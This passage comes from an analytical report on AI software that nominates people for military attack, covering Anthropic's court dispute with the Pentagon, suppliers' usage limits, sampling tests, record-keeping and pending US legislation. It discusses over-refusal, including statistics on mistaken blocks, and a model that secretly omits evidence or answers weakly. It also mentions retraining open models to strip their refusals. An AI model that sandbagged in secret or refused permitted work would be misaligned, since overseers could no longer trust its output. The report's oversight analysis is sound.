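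Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements contradict the majority's dictionary reading. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

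### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract terms it published in February and March 2026 allow all lawful purposes. Under those terms, the military will not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. The terms also rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety software. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had described were "safety theater".

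In February 2025, Google revised its published principles and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In the new version, Google promises appropriate human oversight and refers to widely accepted principles of international law. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. According to news reports, xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard without conditions.

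| Supplier | Limit on weapons | Limit on surveillance | Nominating a foreigner, with a human deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Allowed |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Allowed |
| Google, as reported | No autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight | No domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Allowed with "appropriate" oversight |
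| xAI, as reported | None beyond the law | None beyond the law | Allowed if lawful |

None of these terms clearly forbids nominating people for attack when a human makes the final decision. The appeals court described an autonomous use of Claude in which it identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the weapon. A nomination system only identifies the target. The military also used Claude with Maven in the Iran war while Anthropic's terms included its two limits.

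Google's reported wording comes closest, because it mentions target selection, but its effect depends on what counts as appropriate oversight, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is still a human in the loop. A term that addressed nomination would have to be more specific. For example, it could bar the customer from nominating anyone for attack on the basis of contacts and movements alone, and require the customer to record the evidence of what each person does for the armed group.

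Anthropic's surveillance limits depend on nationality. An agency that used Claude to search every American's phone records for possible militants would probably breach the company's terms, even if the search produced only a watchlist, but the same search in Pakistan or Gaza would not breach them.

### False refusals

In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Judge Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly with the government to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice. A unit under fire could not wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can.

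Base rates matter for refusals as well as nominations. Suppose officers propose 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are unlawful, and the software blocks 80% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. It blocks 80 attacks correctly and 45 wrongly. If only ten of the 1,000 are unlawful, it blocks eight correctly and about 50 wrongly. Most of its refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon get used to overriding them.

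Sending blocked cases to a legal adviser helps. In the example with 100 unlawful attacks, suppose the adviser upholds 90% of the correct blocks and reverses 80% of the wrong ones. The force then carries out 28 unlawful attacks instead of 100 and forgoes nine lawful ones. At an hour per case, the reviews take the adviser 125 hours.

That delay is acceptable for most nominations, since the person on the list will usually still be there tomorrow, but not when soldiers need to stop an incoming rocket. Refusals should therefore come when a name enters the system, and software that guides weapons during a fight should behave predictably. Hegseth's warning about models shutting down applies much more strongly to a missile defence crew than to an analyst compiling a list.

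### Hidden control by a supplier

When a model openly refuses, the officer at least knows that something is missing. If it instead left out evidence or gave a deliberately weak answer, the officer would have no reason to look elsewhere. In the memo, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". The government produced no evidence that Claude had any, but a military can reasonably demand that every supplier protect against them.

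The military can demand that a supplier list the tasks its model will decline, that the model show every refusal, and that the restrictions stay the same until the military has tested a new version. It should not need a company's approval for a use during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a real-time call to authorise exceptions to the limits. If he is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

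### Moving to a less careful product

A supplier's limits also fail if the customer switches to another supplier. Suppose a model would contribute to 100 wrongful nominations without limits and 40 with them, while a less careful rival's model would contribute to 120. If q is the probability that the military switches to the rival because of the limits, the expected number of wrongful nominations is 40(1 − q) + 120q. The limits reduce harm only if this is below 100, so q must be below 75%.

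After Hegseth's comments about other suppliers, Anthropic could hardly assume that q was low. A supplier may still have reasonable moral grounds to refuse to take part in a wrong even if somebody else will, but its refusal then does not protect the people on the list.

Some systems need no outside supplier, so a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect them. SKYNET used a random forest, an ordinary statistical method that the NSA ran itself, and Israeli intelligence reportedly developed Lavender. A military can also download an openly available language model and retrain it to remove its refusals.

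Limits on the military itself avoid this problem because it cannot escape them by changing suppliers. Congress could require the Pentagon to block nominations that rest only on association and to send disputed cases to a lawyer outside the chain of command. The company's role would then narrow to disclosing what its model cannot do reliably and declining the contract if the customer wants it done anyway. But under the September ruling, a company that declines on those grounds risks losing more than the contract.

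## Testing, records and outside oversight

Limits on the system, whether set by Congress or a supplier, help only if someone can tell when it breaks them. Developers of nomination software get little feedback on its mistakes, unlike developers of spam filters, who soon learn the error rate from user reports. They have few confirmed cases to test it on (seven courier phones, for SKYNET), they never learn the true status of most people it scores, and the fighters it is meant to find change their behaviour to avoid detection.

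### Checking a list

The most direct test is to draw names at random from the list and investigate each one, using evidence the software did not have. If investigators check 300 names this way and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%, because a list with 1% errors would still pass this test about 5% of the time. On a list of 37,000 names, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 370 wrongly nominated people.

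Lower error rates need much larger samples:

| To be 95% confident that the error rate is below | Names to check if none is wrong | Names to check if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

At 40 hours per person, 20 investigators working ten-hour days would need 60 days to check 300 people. Many of the checks would be inconclusive. Suppose the investigators find that 240 people are fighters and 15 are civilians, but can't determine the status of the other 45. Precision is 94% if the unresolved cases are left out and 80% if they are counted as civilians. The 80% figure is safer for deciding whether to attack, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

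Sampling the list cannot reveal whom the software missed, because those people are not on it. In the earlier invented population of 2.3 million, a list of 37,000 names left out 6,670 members, or about three in 1,000 of the people off the list. A random sample of 300 people off the list would therefore probably include one member or none. Investigators would find more members by concentrating on people just below the threshold, but they would learn little about fighters whose behavior is unlike that of any fighter the agency knows.

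An agency could avoid some of these problems by testing the software before anyone acts on its list. The software would score everyone, and the agency would seal the scores and mix a random sample of nominated people with people just below the threshold. Investigators who did not know who had been nominated would watch them all for several months and record what each one did. This is slow, and it means spying on people the software did not nominate, which needs its own justification under human rights law.

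### When the system or the enemy changes

A test result applies to one version of the software, one threshold and one body of data, so testers have to repeat the test whenever any of these changes. Between full tests, a smaller routine check can give early warning. Suppose investigators check 50 names chosen at random from the list each week and raise an alarm if ten or more are wrong. While 90% of the list is right, they will raise a false alarm about one week in 40. If that share falls to 80%, they have a 91% chance of raising an alarm within three weeks.

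Fighters can make a good test result obsolete by deliberately changing their behavior. In the earlier town of 1,000 people, the software found 16 of 20 valid targets and wrongly nominated 49 other people. If the fighters learn that changing handsets attracts attention, they may stop doing it, and the software may find only four of them. The phone repairer will keep changing handsets because it is his job. If the software still wrongly nominated 49 people, its precision would fall from about 25% to 8%, and a test on last year's records would not show the drop.

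The US Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### When the dead become training data

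A force that tests its targeting software against its own casualty records can overestimate the software's precision. Suppose the software nominates 900 fighters and 100 phone repairers, and the force kills them all. If staff record everyone killed as a militant, the software's measured precision is 100% instead of 90%.

The errors get worse if developers train the next version on those records. Suppose the armed group had 5,000 members, of whom the agency had already labelled 1,000, and the territory had 500 phone repairers, none of them labelled. After the strikes, the agency has 2,000 labels, which it takes to be 40% of the group, and they include 100 of the 500 repairers, or 20%. Using the earlier formula for positive-unlabelled learning, the software divides 20% by 40% and estimates that someone with a repairer's calling pattern has a 50% chance of being a member, when the true figure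 is zero. The new version will nominate more repairers, and their deaths will produce more false labels.

Surveillance can cause a milder form of the same problem. If an agency investigates only the people its software nominates, it will find new members only among them, and the next version will be even worse at finding members of any other kind.

Staff could prevent much of this by recording a separate status, such as "killed, role unknown", for people they killed without confirming who they were. Developers would then leave those people out of the training and test data until evidence from outside the software established what they had done.

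### The Israeli database of dead fighters

No public evidence shows that the Israeli military trained Lavender on its casualty records. But journalists have reported that the military's counts of dead militants differed greatly depending on who was counting.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call described a classified Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The names reportedly came from the groups' own documents, which soldiers had seized in Gaza and the Guardian had not seen. As of May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in total. The reporters compared this with the Gaza health ministry's count of about 53,000 deaths, which does not separate fighters from civilians. The fighters listed as dead made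 up 17% of that count, which implied that about 83% of the dead were civilians.

The military did not dispute the database or its figures when +972 and Local Call asked about them. It later told the Guardian that the article's figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not specify which figures or systems.

The 83% is a rough estimate. Israeli intelligence does not know about every fighter who died or every new recruit, so the true civilian share could be lower. If the 53,000 dead included another 4,450 fighters, the fighters' share would be 25%. The health ministry's count also leaves out bodies still under the rubble, and nobody knows how many of those were civilians. The 17% also does not measure the precision of Lavender or any other tool. If every strike killed one correctly identified fighter and five bystanders, fighters would be 17% of the dead even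 though every nomination was right.

Israeli officials had publicly put the number of dead militants as high as 20,000. According to the reporters, the army's Southern Command let soldiers report the people they killed as militants without identifying them. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," an intelligence source said. Some of the 11,100 people who make up the difference were probably fighters, but a developer who trained software on the higher count could not tell which.

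The captured documents could also help test a tool like Lavender, because they do not depend on anyone's phone habits. Analysts could count how many nominated people appear in them. A match would show that the group had listed the person on a certain date, though not that he still had a combat role.

### What a usable record contains

Sampling shows how often a system is wrong. To find out why it was wrong about one man, an investigator needs a record of his nomination, and the US military has said it cannot even tell whether it used AI in particular strikes. Several bills in the US Senate would require better records. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, and that Mark Kelly's would make the military keep records of targeting decisions. But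 the bills give little guidance on what the records must contain. A usable record of the phone repairer's nomination might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Call records for March and April, membership of one chat group | Whether the evidence was old or came from someone else's phone |
| Model version | Version 14, with the date of its training data | Whether the current version repeats the mistake |
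| Score | 91% | Whether about 91% of people with this score are fighters |
| Threshold | 90%, signed by the commander and a legal adviser | Whether it fell on days without enough targets |
| Reviewer | Officer 217 | Whether this officer approves almost everyone |
| Time spent | 20 seconds, one of six files opened | Whether the officer read the evidence |
| Reasons | "Linked to two members, changes handsets often" | Whether anyone asked what he did for a living |
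| Outcome | Killed on 3 May; on 9 May his brother produced a shop licence | Whether staff corrected the training data |

The system should also record the names that reviewers rejected. It has to keep the original data too, because an investigator with only the score cannot rerun the calculation. Storing the records would be easy, since 37,000 of them at ten megabytes each would fit on a laptop, but ownership could be an obstacle. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, warns that many military AI systems are proprietary and that the Pentagon may lack the data it needs to monitor them. A contract would therefore have to give the military the records and the right to show them to inspectors.

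Time entries could help to settle disputes such as the one over 20-second reviews in Gaza.

### Which rules reach nomination software

Most rules on military AI were written for weapons, so few require testing, records or outside oversight for software that only proposes names.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover nomination software? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the Pentagon, with waivers | Not if the software is separate from a weapon |
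| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| Draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not binding | No |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binds states that joined the treaty | Disputed |

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, including some that point out possible targets to their operators. It does not cover a program in an intelligence office that produces names for someone else's aircraft to strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive's strictest check is a review by senior officials, but in 2019, seven years after it was first issued, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed that review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need.

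In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in the same memorandum he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover much of what Maven does, but it might not cover a tool that only suggests names, because such a tool does not decide when to strike.

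Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration by October 2024. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train everyone who uses or approves "military AI capabilities" to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording is broad enough to include an officer who reviews nominations, but no inspector checks whether the training happens. The UN draft's similar passage on automation bias applies only to weapons that engage targets themselves. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, compared these weapons with systems that nominate targets and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions, so there is a good case for applying the passage to both.

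Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. A state can skip this review if it regards nomination software as an office tool, and a state that carries out the review does not have to publish the result. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing new weapons.

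### Scrutiny in Congress

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, Oliverio reported. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is probably the notice for this hearing. It comes from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that investigates human rights but cannot pass laws. The commission listed five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon, so no official had to answer the criticism.

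In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask those officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. More than 120 House Democrats had already asked in March what role AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations" in the Iran war, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. An official can answer a question that broad by saying that humans make the final decision. A request for numbers would be harder to deflect, such as how many nominations reviewers rejected last month, how long the median review took, and how many names independent investigators checked and found wrong.

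The annual defence bill is the most likely route to binding rules. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill but only a Senate committee had approved the Senate's. Section 1524 of the House bill would clearly apply to nomination software. It would require the Pentagon's policy to cover AI for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to the text quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Just Security reports that the policy would also have to address testing, auditability and human intervention.

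The House would leave the details to a Pentagon directive, however. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight, worries instead that officials will be slow to loosen restrictions as AI improves. Congress could address both concerns by tying the restrictions to published test results.

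The Senate committee's bill is more detailed but fits nomination software less well. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting and would require commanders to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". A nomination system does not use force, so an officer who can cancel a strike might meet that requirement without knowing why the name was on the list. Commanders would also have to understand the weapon's operational context, but they could do that without understanding the evidence against a particular person. A more useful provision would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which for nomination software could include the wrong names that reviewers caught.

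A separate bipartisan bill comes closer to addressing the problem. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This could have saved the phone repairer if the source was an informant who knew his shop. But the check would add almost nothing if an analyst rereading the same call records counts as a non-AI source. Congress could fix this by requiring commanders to verify targets with evidence that the software did not use.

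Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, they made errors no more often than trained human operators. The same comparison would suit nomination software, but it requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, testers would need about 690 cases each from the software and from human analysts.

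### The civilian harm offices

The outcome column in a nomination record stays empty unless somebody investigates the strike. The Pentagon's civilian harm offices, which exist partly to do this, have lost much of their capacity. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* reports that the department's inspector general found the Pentagon was violating its civilian harm policy and the federal laws behind it. The administration has also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it cannot do so alone because the law requires the centre to exist (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*).

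In the same article, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful in a war with a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be different. He is probably right that nobody could investigate every strike in such a war, but investigators could still take a random sample. Sampling one in 50 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran would give 260 cases, enough for a rough estimate of how often the targeting was wrong.

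None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the civilian harm that AI might cause, and Just Security adds that they do not cover investigations after a strike. A bipartisan group of senators has tried to use the budget instead, moving to freeze 75% of Hegseth's travel money until he hands over unredacted civilian harm investigations, including the one on the Minab school, according to the Truthdig opinion piece *Release the Minab Report*.

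### Inspecting a secret system

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of these systems secret. Fighters who knew which habits raised a score would drop them, while civilians with the same habits would remain on the list. Publishing evidence can expose the informant or tapped phone line it came from. An enemy who knew which patterns the software flagged could also plant false data to make it nominate civilians.

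These reasons justify hiding names, sources and the clues the software uses. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the legal definition of a target, the number of names investigators checked, the share they found wrong and the median review time. Error rates for each town might reveal where surveillance is poor, so a force could publish only the overall figures.

Inspecting the secret parts requires people with security clearances who do not answer to the commander, such as an inspector general's staff or a panel of judges. They should choose the sample themselves, because a unit that chooses its own cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. They also need the power to publish their totals on fixed dates, or the department could hold back the results as it did with the Minab findings. A legal duty to investigate is not enough without access to the data. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court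 required an independent investigation after each targeted killing, but outsiders still cannot examine the data behind Lavender.

Inspectors also need to know that nobody has rewritten the records. Each day the system could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole log. The hash would not reveal the names, but changing a single entry would change it. A year later, an inspector could recompute the hash from the same entries and compare it with the published one. A hash cannot show whether an entry was true when an officer made it or whether a nomination went unlogged. To prevent unlogged nominations, the software that assigns aircraft could refuse any target without a log number.
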